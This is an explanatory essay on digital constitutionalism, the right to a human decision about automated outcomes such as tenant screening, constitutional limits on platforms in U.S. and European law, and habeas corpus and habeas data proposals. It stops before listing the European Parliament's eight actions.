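# Digital constitutionalism and the right to a human decision

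## What do "digital constitutionalism" and "a right to a human decision" mean?

Digital constitutionalism is a body of ideas and rules that applies constitutional values, such as limits on power and fair procedure, to the digital world. It covers governments that use software to make decisions, as well as platforms, the companies whose online services people use to speak, trade or work. A right to a human decision is one such protection. It would let a person facing a decision with serious effects insist that a human make it, or at least review it with the power to change it. *The right to human decision* (2026) reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have endorsed some version of this right, though their proposals have drawn little public attention.

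*Taylor v. Tenant Tracker Inc* (2011), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, describes a background check on Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, who had applied with her husband for federal housing assistance in September 2008. After about a year and a half on the waiting list, the couple met an official of the Benton Public Housing Authority for the check. The authority bought its checks from a private company, Tenant Tracker, which searched public records. The report on Taylor listed five criminal entries. Two were for a Chantel Taylor, convicted of child abuse in Florida, and three were for a different Catherine Taylor, convicted of theft, forgery and drug possession in Illinois. Both women had the same date of birth as the applicant.

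The official, Wanda Taylor (no relation), read the report with the couple in front of her. She doubted the first two entries because of the name "Chantel". The Illinois entries mentioned a tattoo of the word "Troy" on the left ankle, so she checked the applicant's ankle and found none. She struck out the Chantel entries, wrote "no tattoo" in the margin and approved the couple the same day.

The data scientist Cathy O'Neil told this story in a 2016 book, and Aziz Huq, a law professor, retold it in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) to illustrate the fear that machines will treat people unfairly. In Huq's version, Taylor loses her housing assistance because she fails the automated check, and the error comes to light only when someone looks into it. According to the court, however, the check never led to a refusal. The family went without a voucher only because Catherine Taylor had since found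 work and their income no longer qualified. A human did decide this case, but it raises the question of what would have happened if the authority had relied on the report alone. The University of Michigan (2023) found that tenant-screening reports, most of them automated, often make the same kind of mistake, attaching evictions or arrests to the wrong applicant.

### Constitutions, rights and procedure

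A constitution sets up the offices of a state, divides power among them and limits what they may do to people. Many of these limits are rights. In *What is digital constitutionalism?* (2018), the legal scholar Edoardo Celeste recounts how constitutionalism, the thinking behind constitutions, took hold at the end of the eighteenth century as a replacement for absolute monarchy.

A substantive right protects a thing or a freedom, such as speech or privacy. A procedural right concerns how someone reaches a decision, including whether the person affected hears of it in advance, gets reasons, can answer and can appeal. A right to housing, where a country recognises one, is substantive. Whether Taylor could explain that she was not the woman from Illinois before anyone turned her down was a matter of procedure. A fair procedure does not guarantee a favourable decision, nor is one always needed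 to reach the correct decision.

Due process is the constitutional requirement that a state use fair procedure before it takes away liberty, property or a benefit. Huq describes its core as notice and some kind of hearing. American lawyers have argued for decades over how much of a hearing this requires, and an exchange of written papers is sometimes enough. But Huq suggests that the word "hearing" is hard to make sense of when no human listens to the argument or reads it.

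A right to a human decision is procedural too. It would have given Taylor a person to talk to, but it would not have guaranteed a voucher. It applies to consequential decisions, meaning those with legal effects on a person or similarly serious effects on income, liberty, housing, health or voice. A spam filter hiding the wrong email is not nearly serious enough to count.

### How software decides

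The oldest method is the fixed rule, in which a programmer writes down the steps and the computer applies them in the same way to every file. For example, a rule might refuse any applicant whose household income exceeds the limit. Tenant Tracker's search seems to have worked roughly like this, returning records that shared the applicant's date of birth and carried either her name or a possible alias. Anyone who can read such a rule can find its faults. But the rule uses only the facts its author thought to include, and Tenant Tracker's search did not include a comparison of ankles.

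A risk score puts a statistical pattern in place of the written rule. Many newer scores use machine learning, in which software finds which characteristics went together with which outcomes in past cases. Suppose that of every 100 past tenants who resembled an applicant on paper, 30 fell behind on the rent. The applicant scores 30 percent, and a landlord who rejects everyone above 25 percent rejects her. The figure may be accurate for the group even if she would have paid on time. It also depends on whom the designers included in the group. Huq recounts *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a Wisconsin defendant challenged the use of a risk score at sentencing. The defence's expert testified that the court did not know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge but held that a score may not be the determinative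 factor in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community.

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn from enormous collections of writing to predict which words come next, and their developers then train them further to follow instructions. An office can give such a model the rules and the whole file, including letters, and get back a decision with written reasons. This loosens a practical limit on machine decisions that seemed firm a few years ago. In 2020, Huq considered machine decisions feasible where the volume was high and past data plentiful, which excluded many of the matters that courts settle by trial. Mohammad Owais Farooqui, in *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge* (2026), describes courts around the world increasingly using AI to assist or guide judges' decisions. Data protection authorities acknowledged the wider trend in a Global Privacy Assembly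 resolution, *Human Oversight of Automated Decisions* (2025).

Given Taylor's file, a language model might well have flagged the odd first name and the tattoo and requested a photograph. It might equally have written a fluent refusal citing five criminal records. Unlike a bare score, written reasons give an applicant something to dispute. They are less useful as evidence of how the system reached its result, because a model can generate a plausible justification for either answer.

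### Digital constitutionalism and its critics

Taylor faced a public office, but companies own much of the software that governs daily life, and the first scholars of digital constitutionalism focused mainly on them. Celeste traces the term's history in *Conceptual Approaches to Digital Constitutionalism*. Between about 2009 and 2018, writers used it to mean applying constitutional principles to multinational technology firms. Some extended it to "Internet bills of rights", which are non-binding declarations by civil society groups. Italy's Chamber of Deputies produced a similar Declaration of Internet Rights, which politicians drafted with academics, journalists and people from the industry. Later scholars also applied the term to the work of courts and legislatures.

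Celeste tries to combine all of this by defining digital constitutionalism as an "ideology" that aims to establish and guarantee a framework of norms for protecting fundamental rights and for "the balancing of powers in the digital environment". "Ideology" here is a neutral term for a set of ideals and values, and does not imply that anyone is deceived. The norms can include a constitutional amendment, a court ruling, an ordinary statute that serves a constitutional function, and even a company's internal rules. Celeste also distinguishes the ideals from their results. A law that protects internet users is an output of digital constitutionalism, and "constitutionalisation" is the process that turns the ideals into such laws.

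Critics attack that breadth first. *Against Digital Constitutionalism* (2024) describes "digital constitutionalism" as an umbrella term for many different legal instruments and political wishes. Jane Reis Gonçalves Pereira and Clara Iglesias Keller, whom Celeste quotes at length, complain of "conceptual disarray".

A more cynical objection is that constitutional language is a façade that makes companies' power look legitimate and so strengthens the power it was supposed to restrain. Facebook used to call its terms of service a "Statement of Rights and Responsibilities", and commentators have compared its Oversight Board, which the company set up to rule on the hardest disputes over content, to a private supreme court.

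Traditional constitutional scholars also object because, in their view, a constitution draws its authority from the people of a state, and a company that regulates itself has no such people to draw it from. Róisín Costello would abandon the term "digital constitutionalism" altogether. *Reimagining Digital Constitutionalism* tries to answer the critics by treating it as a discourse, roughly a shared way of arguing about digital power.

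The complaint that "digital constitutionalism" is too broad is reasonable, because applying the term to both a constitutional court's judgment and a platform's house rules does little to show which of them anyone can enforce. A right to a human decision is easier to define, and people can argue for or against it without agreeing on a name for the larger project. Several rival theories address the separate question of why companies should face constitutional limits at all.

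### Three forms of the right

Some lawyers phrase the right negatively, as a right not to be subject to automated decision-making. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI does this in *From digital rights to international human rights*. Either wording can refer to different demands. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a human decide instead, and a right that excludes machines from certain kinds of decision entirely.

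To see how they differ, suppose Tenant Tracker's report had automatically triggered a refusal by the Benton authority, with no meaningful human involvement. The decision would then have been solely automated.

Under a right to contest, Taylor could ask a person to review the refusal after receiving it. Legislators favour this form. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found it in 12 of 19 policies on solely automated decisions. The right would have helped her if the authority had told her about the five entries, and if the reviewer had the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different result. Its main weakness is delay. Wanda Taylor settled the matter in one meeting, but when a tenant disputes a report, the screening company has 30 days to respond, and by then the landlord may have given the apartment to someone else, as The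 Markup's *Investigations and Tools* describes.

A right to opt out would have let Taylor ask for a human decision before the software ran. She had unusually good reason to ask, because other record searches had already confused her with the Illinois woman and she had sued reporting companies twice. An applicant without that history would be unlikely to know to ask. O'Neil still counts the lack of any way out among the worst features of such systems, according to SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On* (2026). But opting out would have changed less than it seems, because federal rules required the authority to screen applicants for drug-related crime, violence and sex offences. An official working by hand would also have had to search criminal records and could have found the same namesakes.

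Excluding machines protects people who never complain, because it does not require the applicant to do anything. Its effect depends on what the rule excludes. A rule against any use of software would have prevented the search itself, along with any speed and coverage it offered. A narrower rule would forbid only automated refusals. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a system for allocating humanitarian aid, adopts a rule of this kind, under which the software may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. If the Benton authority had followed that rule, Tenant Tracker's report would still have gone to Wanda Taylor.

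Huq suggests that claims to a human decision are about when a person gets involved, since people design and run even the most automated system. For example, someone at Tenant Tracker decided that "Chantel" might be an alias for "Catherine". A right to contest brings a person in after the result, while an opt-out involves one from the start. The boundary is hard to draw in the mixed cases that are now common. In the actual Arkansas decision, software found the records and an official judged them. That decision would probably have fallen outside Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the best-known legal version of the right, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If the official had signed every report without reading it, a person would still have been named on the file but would have exercised no judgment.

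### Where the two ideas meet

Digital constitutionalism is about whose power needs limits, and a right to a human decision is one such limit. In Taylor's case, the housing authority and Tenant Tracker both held power over her. Due process applied to the housing authority because it was part of the state. Tenant Tracker was a private company, and American constitutional rights mostly restrain the state.

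Taylor sued the company under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires reporting agencies to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The district court dismissed the claim. It found no evidence that the report was "technically inaccurate", since the two other women had committed the crimes listed, or that the company had been negligent. In *Taylor v. Tenant Tracker, Inc* (2013), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld the dismissal because a brief episode of frustration was not actual damage. In June 2026 the same appeals court ruled for another reporting agency, which had put a twin brother's speeding ticket on a job applicant's background check. *Eighth Circuit Holds Consumer Reporting Agency's Reliance on Official Court Website Satisfies* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) explains that the agency's reliance on an official court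 website was enough. Neither ruling required the company to have a person check the match before the report went out.

Someone who finds that result too lenient could want constitutional limits on such companies and still think that better-tested software would protect applicants more than a human reviewer. Huq reaches a similar conclusion about the state, preferring a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. Someone else could consistently demand a human official in every housing office and see no reason to hold a private company to a constitution.

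## Why apply constitutional limits to private platforms?

In November 1999 a regional court in Bonn ordered the operator of an internet chat room to readmit a user it had banned. The chat room was private property, but its owner had not set rules for its use beforehand. The judges relied on the principle of good faith in the German civil code. Celeste (2019), in *Digital constitutionalism*, points out that the court could have invoked freedom of expression or the rule of law but did not. The ruling still imposed a limit that constitutions place on governments, namely that people should be able to know the rules before they are punished for breaking them.

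The banned user could presumably have found another chat room, but leaving a large platform today is harder. Facebook and YouTube each have more than two billion users, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), and someone who leaves cannot take an audience or a customer base along. This weakens the argument, made by defenders of platforms, that a platform is a business and anyone who dislikes its rules can leave. Giovanni De Gregorio, a scholar of European digital law, describes how private freedoms, such as the freedom to run a business, become unchecked powers.

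### States, platforms and users

Constitutional lawyers traditionally pictured two parties, the state and the individual. The American scholar Jack Balkin added the platform as a third and described free speech as a triangle. Pollicino (2023) starts from this image in *The quadrangular shape of the geometry of digital power(s)*.

States regulate platforms openly, by statute. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 frees platforms from most liability for what their users post and for removing it or leaving it up. A separate copyright statute protects them only if they take down infringing material when the owner complains. *Digital constitutionalism* (Suzor, 2016) reports that Google was receiving over 65 million such complaints a month about its search results by 2016. Google and other large companies went well beyond the statute's requirements because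 copyright owners kept pressing them.

States also press platforms to act on their behalf. If an official orders a post deleted, the user who wrote it can challenge the order as censorship. But if the official informally asks the platform to remove the post, and the platform does so under its own terms of service, the user faces a private company that owes no constitutional duties. Suzor uses an existing term for this technique, the "invisible handshake", and notes that governments also use it to obtain information about users.

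American courts only partly restrain officials from pressuring platforms to remove speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it rejected a challenge to federal officials' contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs could not tie their injuries closely enough to the officials. The platforms had their own moderation policies, so it was hard to show which decisions the officials had caused. A government can also lead platforms to suppress speech without contacting them. If a platform can be fined for what it leaves up but not for what it takes down, it has good reason to delete too much, an effect Balkin calls collateral censorship.

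Platforms govern users by writing the rules, designing the software, deciding which posts people see and closing accounts. They can also resist states. In 2021, while Australia was preparing a law to make platforms pay news publishers, Facebook blocked news for its Australian users. It restored news days later, after the government agreed to negotiate.

An individual faces the power of the state and the platform at once, and often cannot tell which is acting. When a platform removes a post, the author may not know whether a statute required the removal, an official asked for it, or the company disliked the post. The reason for the removal determines whether the author has a constitutional claim.

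### Holding platforms to their own rules

Nicolas Suzor, an Australian law professor, starts from the observation that a platform's terms of service work like a constitution but are legally a consumer contract. The terms establish who holds power in a place where people spend much of their lives. In 2009 Mark Zuckerberg called Facebook's terms "the governing document" and promised users a say in them. Votes on changes would bind the company if more than 30 percent of active users took part. By the end of 2012 Facebook had withdrawn the promise. Of the 668,872 users who voted on that and other changes, 88 percent were opposed, but Facebook had more than a billion users, so turnout was too low to bind it.

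Suzor proposes to judge such rules by the values of the rule of law. Users should genuinely consent to the rules, which should be transparent, reasonably stable and the same for everyone. The platform should enforce them fairly and respect human rights. Suzor compared the terms of fifteen large English-language platforms with these standards. Most reserved the right to close an account at any time, for any reason or none. Facebook and its subsidiary Instagram were the exceptions. Their terms allowed closure only for a violation or some legal risk to the company, but Suzor found this wording broad enough to leave them in almost complete control. Only about half of the platforms promised to tell users when the terms changed.

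Suzor proposes turning these standards into law by developing contract law in line with constitutional values. Celeste contrasts this with the American scholar Paul Schiff Berman's proposal that courts apply the Constitution directly to platforms. In the book *Lawless*, Suzor rejects treating platforms like states. Governments control armies and prisons, and the safeguards against them are slow and expensive. Suzor writes that applying the same standards to a platform would be "disastrous", and instead asks for more limited protections: clearer rules, explanations users can understand and independent appeals. Courts, legislators and public pressure would push companies to accept them.

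The Bonn judgment shows how far contract law can go and where it might stop. The operator lost because it had no rules. A modern platform's rules include a clause that lets it end the relationship at will, so to rule for the user, a judge would have to refuse to enforce a clause the user had agreed to. Mills (2024), in *A Contractual Approach to Social Media Governance*, would justify this through relational contract theory, which considers the whole continuing relationship between the parties, and would place duties of fairness on platforms. Woods, in *The New Social Contracts*, also wants contract law to do more, but concedes that it is not the best tool for protecting public values. Celeste adds the practical difficulty that contract law is national, while a platform's users may live in a hundred countries.

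Róisín Costello objects to the term "digital constitutionalism" in *Faux ami* because it borrows legitimacy without the structures of government that earn it. Facebook's experiment with voting gives her objection some support. The company looked more democratic for three years, but it had written the voting rule and chosen the threshold itself, and it then abolished the votes.

Suzor argues that constitutional vocabulary exposes failings that contract law hides. A clause allowing termination "for any reason, or no reason" is unremarkable in a consumer contract, but looks much worse when judged by whether it prevents arbitrary power. This argument is persuasive when an outsider applies the test, as Suzor did, but much less so when a company uses constitutional terms to describe itself.

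### Why American users cannot invoke the Constitution

Berman's more direct approach conflicts with the state action doctrine, under which the U.S. Bill of Rights binds public authorities but not private parties. The doctrine's defenders think it protects liberty, because the state would intrude on a private host's freedom if a judge could make the host justify whom it allows to speak.

Prager University, a conservative media organisation, tested the doctrine after YouTube restricted some of its videos. It argued that YouTube had become a public square and so had to respect the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in 2020 because hosting speech on a private platform, whatever its size, is not a function that only the state has traditionally performed. Supporters of the public-square argument had relied on *Packingham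 v. North Carolina* (2017), where the Supreme Court described social media as among the most important places for exchanging views. But that case concerned a state law that kept people off social media, so the ruling limited the state rather than private platforms. Pollicino finds that American courts have accepted the public-forum argument only for accounts that officials use in their public role, where blocking critics may violate the critics' rights.

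Users might have been disappointed if Prager had won. The First Amendment prevents the government from removing most lawful speech because of its content. Pollicino warns that a platform under the same rule would struggle to act against harmful but legal disinformation. Much ordinary abuse would be just as hard to remove.

### When moderation is itself speech

Florida and Texas tried to impose by statute the limits on platforms that courts had refused to impose. In 2021 both states passed laws restricting content moderation (the filtering, ranking, labelling and removal of users' posts). Texas barred large platforms from "censoring" users on the basis of viewpoint. Both laws also required platforms to give reasons when they removed or altered a post. NetChoice and another trade association, whose members include Facebook and YouTube, sued, and the appeals courts split. The Eleventh Circuit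 thought Florida's law was probably unconstitutional and that explaining millions of decisions a day would be too burdensome. The Fifth Circuit, ruling on Texas's law, held that moderation was not speech. It also held that the explanations would not be an undue burden, since platforms would only have to expand their existing complaints processes.

The Supreme Court unanimously set both judgments aside in July 2024 and sent the cases back to the lower courts. The associations had challenged the laws "on their face", meaning in all their uses, so they had to show that a substantial number of those uses were unconstitutional compared with the legitimate ones. The lower courts had looked mainly at services like Facebook's News Feed and had hardly considered whether the laws also covered direct messages, for instance, or how they would affect them.

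A majority then explained why Texas would probably lose over the main feeds, relying on older cases about other kinds of host. The Court had ruled in 1974 that Florida could not force a newspaper to print a candidate's reply to criticism, and in 1995 that Massachusetts could not make a parade's organisers admit a group whose message they did not want. On this reasoning, someone who compiles other people's speech into an expressive product is also speaking, even if they accept nearly everything. A state also may not override those choices to produce what it considers a better balance of opinion.

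Together with the state action doctrine, this means American users cannot invoke the First Amendment against a platform, even though the platform can invoke it against a law passed for their benefit.

Commentators still disagree about how much moderation the ruling protects. Kosseff reads it as reaffirming nearly three decades of hands-off treatment of online speech. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, argues that it covers only choices that enforce a platform's own content guidelines. Hogan Lovells' *Online speech showdown* notes that the majority left open the status of algorithms that do not express anything, which might include feeds based only on each user's clicks. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a company tells an AI system to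 remove "hateful" posts and the system itself determines what is hateful. If not, legislators would have more freedom to regulate automated removals than removals by human moderators.

Other kinds of law remain available. The EFF, a digital rights group, explains that competition law faces a less demanding test because it does not target editorial choices. The Court did not settle whether a state can require platforms to explain individual decisions. It told the lower courts to ask, for each service, whether the duty unduly burdens expression. This may be the most important question *Moody* left open for anyone who wants platforms to give reasons or hear appeals.

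The answers have been slow to arrive. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit called for detailed fact-finding in the Texas case, which irritated Techdirt, a technology news site that opposes both laws. Missouri's attorney general drew a very different lesson from the Supreme Court's ruling and in May 2025 announced a rule that would make platforms let users choose outside moderators. Techdirt considered this the opposite of what the justices had written. In Florida, Judge Robert Hinkle, who had first blocked the state's law five years earlier, refused in June 2026 to decide the case for either side without a trial, even though he doubted that anyone could comply with the law, according to Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026). Techdirt also reported that the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio that month over a different sort of law, which restricts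 minors' use of social media.

### Europe's route through the courts

European judges have had more freedom because several European legal systems recognise horizontal effect, the application of constitutional rights between private parties. It comes in two forms, and the indirect form goes back to the 1958 *Lüth* judgment of Germany's Constitutional Court. Erich Lüth had called for a boycott of a film by a director who had made Nazi propaganda, and a civil court had ordered him to stop. The Constitutional Court sided with Lüth, holding that civil judges must interpret private law in the light of basic rights, including freedom of expression. The effect is indirect because judges still decide the dispute under private law.

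Direct horizontal effect lets a private party rely on the right itself against another private party. In 1976 the European Court of Justice allowed Gabrielle Defrenne, a flight attendant, to claim equal pay from the airline Sabena under a treaty article addressed only to governments.

The Bonn judges could have taken the indirect route by reading "good faith" in the light of the user's freedom of expression. The result would have been the same, because the operator had no rules permitting the ban. Where a platform's terms do permit a ban, a constitutional right might give the judge a reason to override them.

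Oreste Pollicino, an Italian constitutional lawyer, argues that the European Court of Justice used horizontal effect against technology companies without admitting it. In *Google Spain* (2014), Mario Costeja González wanted Google to stop linking his name to old newspaper notices about his debts. The Court interpreted a data protection directive in light of the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and held that people can require a search engine to remove such links in some circumstances. Pollicino sympathises with the Court, which acted while legislators were doing little. But the judgment, which was intended to restrain Google, also gave it a judge's job of weighing one person's privacy against the public's right to information, with no procedure to follow.

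Pollicino concludes that new rights may have little practical effect without fair procedures, and welcomes the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 as a turn towards such procedures. Procedures may also be easier to share across the Atlantic than European ideas about privacy, because Americans already have a tradition of due process. That looks less likely after *Moody*. The duties to explain in the Florida and Texas laws were also procedural, yet the Eleventh Circuit thought Florida's was unlikely to survive a constitutional challenge.

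### From market freedom to regulation

De Gregorio covers much of the same history but puts more weight on legislation. Around 2000, the EU wanted online commerce to grow and placed few duties on companies. Under its E-Commerce Directive, a company hosting users' material was generally liable for illegal content only if it knew about the content and failed to act. The courts then began to enforce privacy rights, and legislators followed with binding duties, starting with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016. De Gregorio traces this shift to the place of human dignity in European constitutions written after the Second World War, which makes them less tolerant of private freedoms that damage the rights of others. Lawmakers' task is to turn constitutional values into enforceable duties, so that companies no longer decide for themselves how much protection users deserve. In *Why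 and How the State Should Regulate the Internet*, Pajuste (2025) also argues that the state should intervene because public debate and democratic values need it.

Explaining digital constitutionalism through Europe's post-war history opens it to the complaint that it is a European theory with global ambitions. Pollicino compares only the EU and the United States, and describes the spread of the GDPR to places such as Brazil and California as a kind of legal "colonisation". A sharper complaint is that legal scholars announced a "constitutional moment" only when corporate power began to trouble users in rich countries, although people in former colonies had long lived with the power of multinational companies.

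De Gregorio can reply that the theory does not prescribe one answer, since each constitutional tradition will respond to platforms in its own way. Pollicino likewise deliberately limits the comparison to liberal democracies. These replies address the charge of imposing European values, but they also narrow the theory. It can explain why the EU regulates platforms while the US federal government mostly does not. It is much less useful to a user in a country whose government is the greater danger, where a law giving the state more control over platforms could make matters worse.

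Another objection, made by Rachel Griffin, is that rule-of-law reforms risk legitimising unequal power if they leave the structure of the digital economy unchanged. This applies especially to the procedural laws that Pollicino favours. A regulator may spend years on whether a cookie banner is clear enough without asking whether the company should track people at all. Such critics also reject the idea that platforms grew powerful because law was absent. The European Commission, for example, approved Google's purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick, and under the GDPR, direct marketing may count as a legitimate reason for processing personal data.

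Europe's Digital Markets Act, passed alongside the Digital Services Act, partly addresses this objection by placing duties on the largest "gatekeeper" companies to limit their market power. Pollicino also warns against "procedural fetishism", in which procedure loses touch with the values it is meant to serve. Neither point fully answers the objection, because a company can comply with both acts and still make its money from advertising and personal data. But someone who has lost an account needs an explanation and an appeal now, which a plan to restructure the industry does not provide.

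### Limits from within

Gunther Teubner, a German legal sociologist, looks for constitutional limits outside the state. His theory of societal constitutionalism describes modern society as a set of systems, such as politics, the economy and science. Politics runs on power, the economy on money and science on claims to truth. Each system tends to expand into the others, as when newspapers choose stories for the clicks that a platform's algorithm rewards. In Teubner's account, state constitutions were a response to the expansion of politics, and other systems need rules that limit their expansion too. He expects these rules to develop partly within each system, through conflict and outside pressure, before the law adopts them.

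Celeste describes how the scholar Karavas applied this idea to the Bonn case. The judges faulted the operator for having no rules but did not supply their own, which nudged the chat room into developing its own constitution. A court following this approach would press platforms to create rules that users can contest, but would let the platforms decide much of what those rules say.

The worry about false legitimacy is stronger here because the theory allows a company's own norms to count as constitutional. Angelo Golia, who brings Teubner's ideas to digital constitutionalism, sees Meta's Oversight Board as a possible opening for social demands within a profit-driven company. A critic could see the board as cosmetic. As a safeguard, Golia counts norms as constitutional only if they restrain the system in practice as well as help it run, so a rule that never required the company to give anything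 up would not qualify.

Golia also takes the economic objection more seriously than most writers in the field. In Golia's view, mass data collection does harm to society as a whole that individual consent cannot address, even if every user gives it. One proposed remedy is a tax that rises with a platform's active users or the data it processes, whether or not it makes a profit. Another would give representatives of workers, the press, public health and the environment a say in large companies' decisions. A third would tie tax breaks or legal immunities to agreements to share profits with the people whose work and data produce them.

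Unlike an appeals process, these measures would change a company's incentives. But platforms are unlikely to adopt them voluntarily. Golia accepts that much of the pressure must come from states, so even a theory that looks beyond the state depends on legislators willing to tax some of the world's richest companies. In the United States, such laws would probably have a better chance in court if they didn't regulate which posts platforms carry.

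## What have proposals for a digital habeas corpus asked for?

Habeas corpus is the court order that makes a jailer bring a prisoner before a judge and justify the detention. Since the late 1980s, lawyers and politicians have borrowed its name for protections as different as access to personal files, limits on mass surveillance and control over intimate images. Part of the appeal is that the writ can get someone out of a cell quickly. Most digital versions have taken less from it than the name suggests.

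### How the writ works

A prisoner, or someone acting for the prisoner, applies to a judge for a writ of habeas corpus. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of writ; return; hearing; decision* (2023) requires a federal judge to respond "forthwith", either by issuing the writ or by ordering the jailer to show why it should not issue, unless the application shows that the prisoner has no case. The jailer has three days to reply, and the judge can add up to twenty more for good cause. Under the U.S. Code's *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* (2023), the reply must certify "the true cause of the detention", and a hearing normally follows within five days. The jailer usually has to bring the prisoner to the hearing, and the judge can order release if the reasons for detention are inadequate. Convicted prisoners who use the writ to reopen their cases face separate rules and often much longer waits.

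In 1679 the English Parliament set deadlines for answering a writ of habeas corpus, complaining that sheriffs and jailers were ignoring one writ after another while people entitled to bail stayed in prison. Sheriffs and jailers now had three days to produce the prisoner and state the true causes of imprisonment, with more time for long journeys and an exception for treason and felony.

A deadline for explaining a decision does little if any explanation will be accepted. In Darnel's Case (1627), a jailer replied that he was holding the prisoner by "special command" of the king, and the court accepted this. The House of Commons responded with resolutions and then the Petition of Right, according to vLex's *Habeas Corpus*. The Petition, to which the king assented, declared that judges could use the writ to examine the underlying cause of a detention. A benefits office that tells a judge "the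 system flagged her" gives much the same kind of answer as Darnel's jailer. A digital counterpart to the writ would therefore need a judge, a deadline, a duty on the power-holder to explain, and legal standards that the explanation must meet.

### Habeas data in Latin America

Brazil's 1988 constitution, written after two decades of military rule, created a legal action called habeas data. It lets people see the information that public bodies hold about them and have it corrected. Paraguay and Peru adopted their own versions in the early 1990s. Argentina's 1994 version also covers private databases that exist to supply information to others. It lets people demand that false or discriminatory data be deleted or kept confidential, and it protects the secrecy of journalists' sources.

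A 1997 Brazilian statute sets out the steps. The applicant first asks the data holder for access or a correction, and can go to court if the holder refuses or doesn't decide within ten days (fifteen for a correction). The judge gives the holder ten days to respond. The public prosecutor then has five days to comment, and the judge has another five to rule. Courts must give these cases priority over all others except habeas corpus and one other urgent action.

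Habeas data descends from the writ of habeas corpus. A judge hears the case, there are deadlines, and whoever holds the data must respond. In Argentina, Catherine Taylor could have used it against Tenant Tracker over her background check, but she would have had to know that the company held a file on her. Unlike prisoners, who almost always know they are detained, people often learn about a database only after it has harmed them.

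Habeas data also covers only the data. If an agency refuses someone housing based on accurate records, a court has nothing to correct, even if the scoring rule was crude. The action does not give the person a right to a human decision or a better one.

### Rodotà's electronic body

Stefano Rodotà, an Italian jurist and the first head of the country's data protection authority, gave the comparison its most influential form in Europe. His 2005 essay *Persona, libertà, tecnologia* describes an "electronic body" made up of all the personal information that databases hold about someone. It exists alongside the physical body, and companies can buy and sell it without provoking the outrage that a trade in human bodies would. Rodotà traces habeas corpus to Magna Carta's promise that the king would not lay hands on a free man, and argues that personal liberty is in danger without strong protection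 for the electronic body.

Rodotà gives the example of a Californian primary school that made pupils wear electronic tags to track their movements. One girl told her parents she did not want to become a packet of cereal. The tag let the school treat her body as an object that a machine could locate, even though it did not confine her.

In *Of Machines and Men. The Road to Identity*, Rodotà says that habeas corpus protects the physical body and habeas data extends that protection to the electronic body. He sees the two united in a 2008 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia had allowed its intelligence service to break secretly into people's computers. The court struck down this power and recognised a new basic right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems, including laptops and mobile phones. Officials may override the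 right only if a judge approves and facts point to a concrete danger to people's lives, bodies or freedom, or to the foundations of the state.

The German safeguard involves a judge and sets demanding legal grounds, but it works more like a search warrant than habeas corpus, because the judge reviews the case before the state acts and the person affected does not have to complain. This is probably the better model for secret surveillance, since the targets do not know they have anything to complain about.

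*La inteligencia artificial y el cuerpo humano digital* (Fanni, 2020) builds on Rodotà and calls for a modern Magna Carta for the digital body. Fanni points out that privacy began as a right to be let alone, modelled on an owner's right to keep others off their property. Such a right has obvious limits for people who hand over data all day to work, shop and talk to friends.

Rodotà also called for a new bill of rights for the internet, and later helped write one. He chaired a commission of Italy's Chamber of Deputies whose draft was open to public comment for five months. The draft received 14,000 visits and 590 opinions, according to WAN-IFRA (2015), an association of news publishers. Laura Boldrini, the chamber's speaker, announced the finished declaration on 28 July 2015. Kettemann (2015), in *Forza Internet Rights*, quotes her as saying this was the first time a parliament had produced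 a declaration on internet rights "of constitutional inspiration and international scope".

IGF Italia's *Declaration of Internet Rights* has fourteen articles, several of which set out substantive rights such as internet access and anonymity. Article 7 would make people's devices and communications inviolable unless a court gives reasoned authorisation, much as the German judges required. Article 8 would prohibit any judicial or administrative decision that significantly affects someone's private sphere and rests solely on automated profiling. Platforms would have to notify users of changes to their terms and let them leave with a copy of their data. To protect the public's access to information, anyone could appeal to the courts if a search engine agreed to hide a link about someone.

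None of these articles sets a deadline, and nobody can sue under them. Rodotà himself said the declaration had cultural and political rather than legal value. Pollicino and Bassini saw this as the limit of the whole Italian project, which was meant to give internet rights a constitutional basis but produced no constitutional or legislative provisions.

### The European Parliament's eight actions

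In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. The European Parliament's civil liberties committee held an inquiry, and on 12 March 2014 the full Parliament adopted the resulting resolution by 544 votes to 78, with 60 abstentions. The resolution, *US NSA surveillance programme, surveillance bodies in various Member States* (2014), condemned the indiscriminate collection of communications by American and some European agencies. Members also threatened to block a planned trade agreement with the United States if the blanket surveillance did not stop.

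The resolution launched "A European Digital Habeas Corpus", which consists of eight actions. Parliament's own summary mentions eight but lists only six, and the digital rights group Access Now counted seven. The European Parliament's *Report on the US NSA surveillance programme* (2014), the committee text that went to the plenary, lists all eight.

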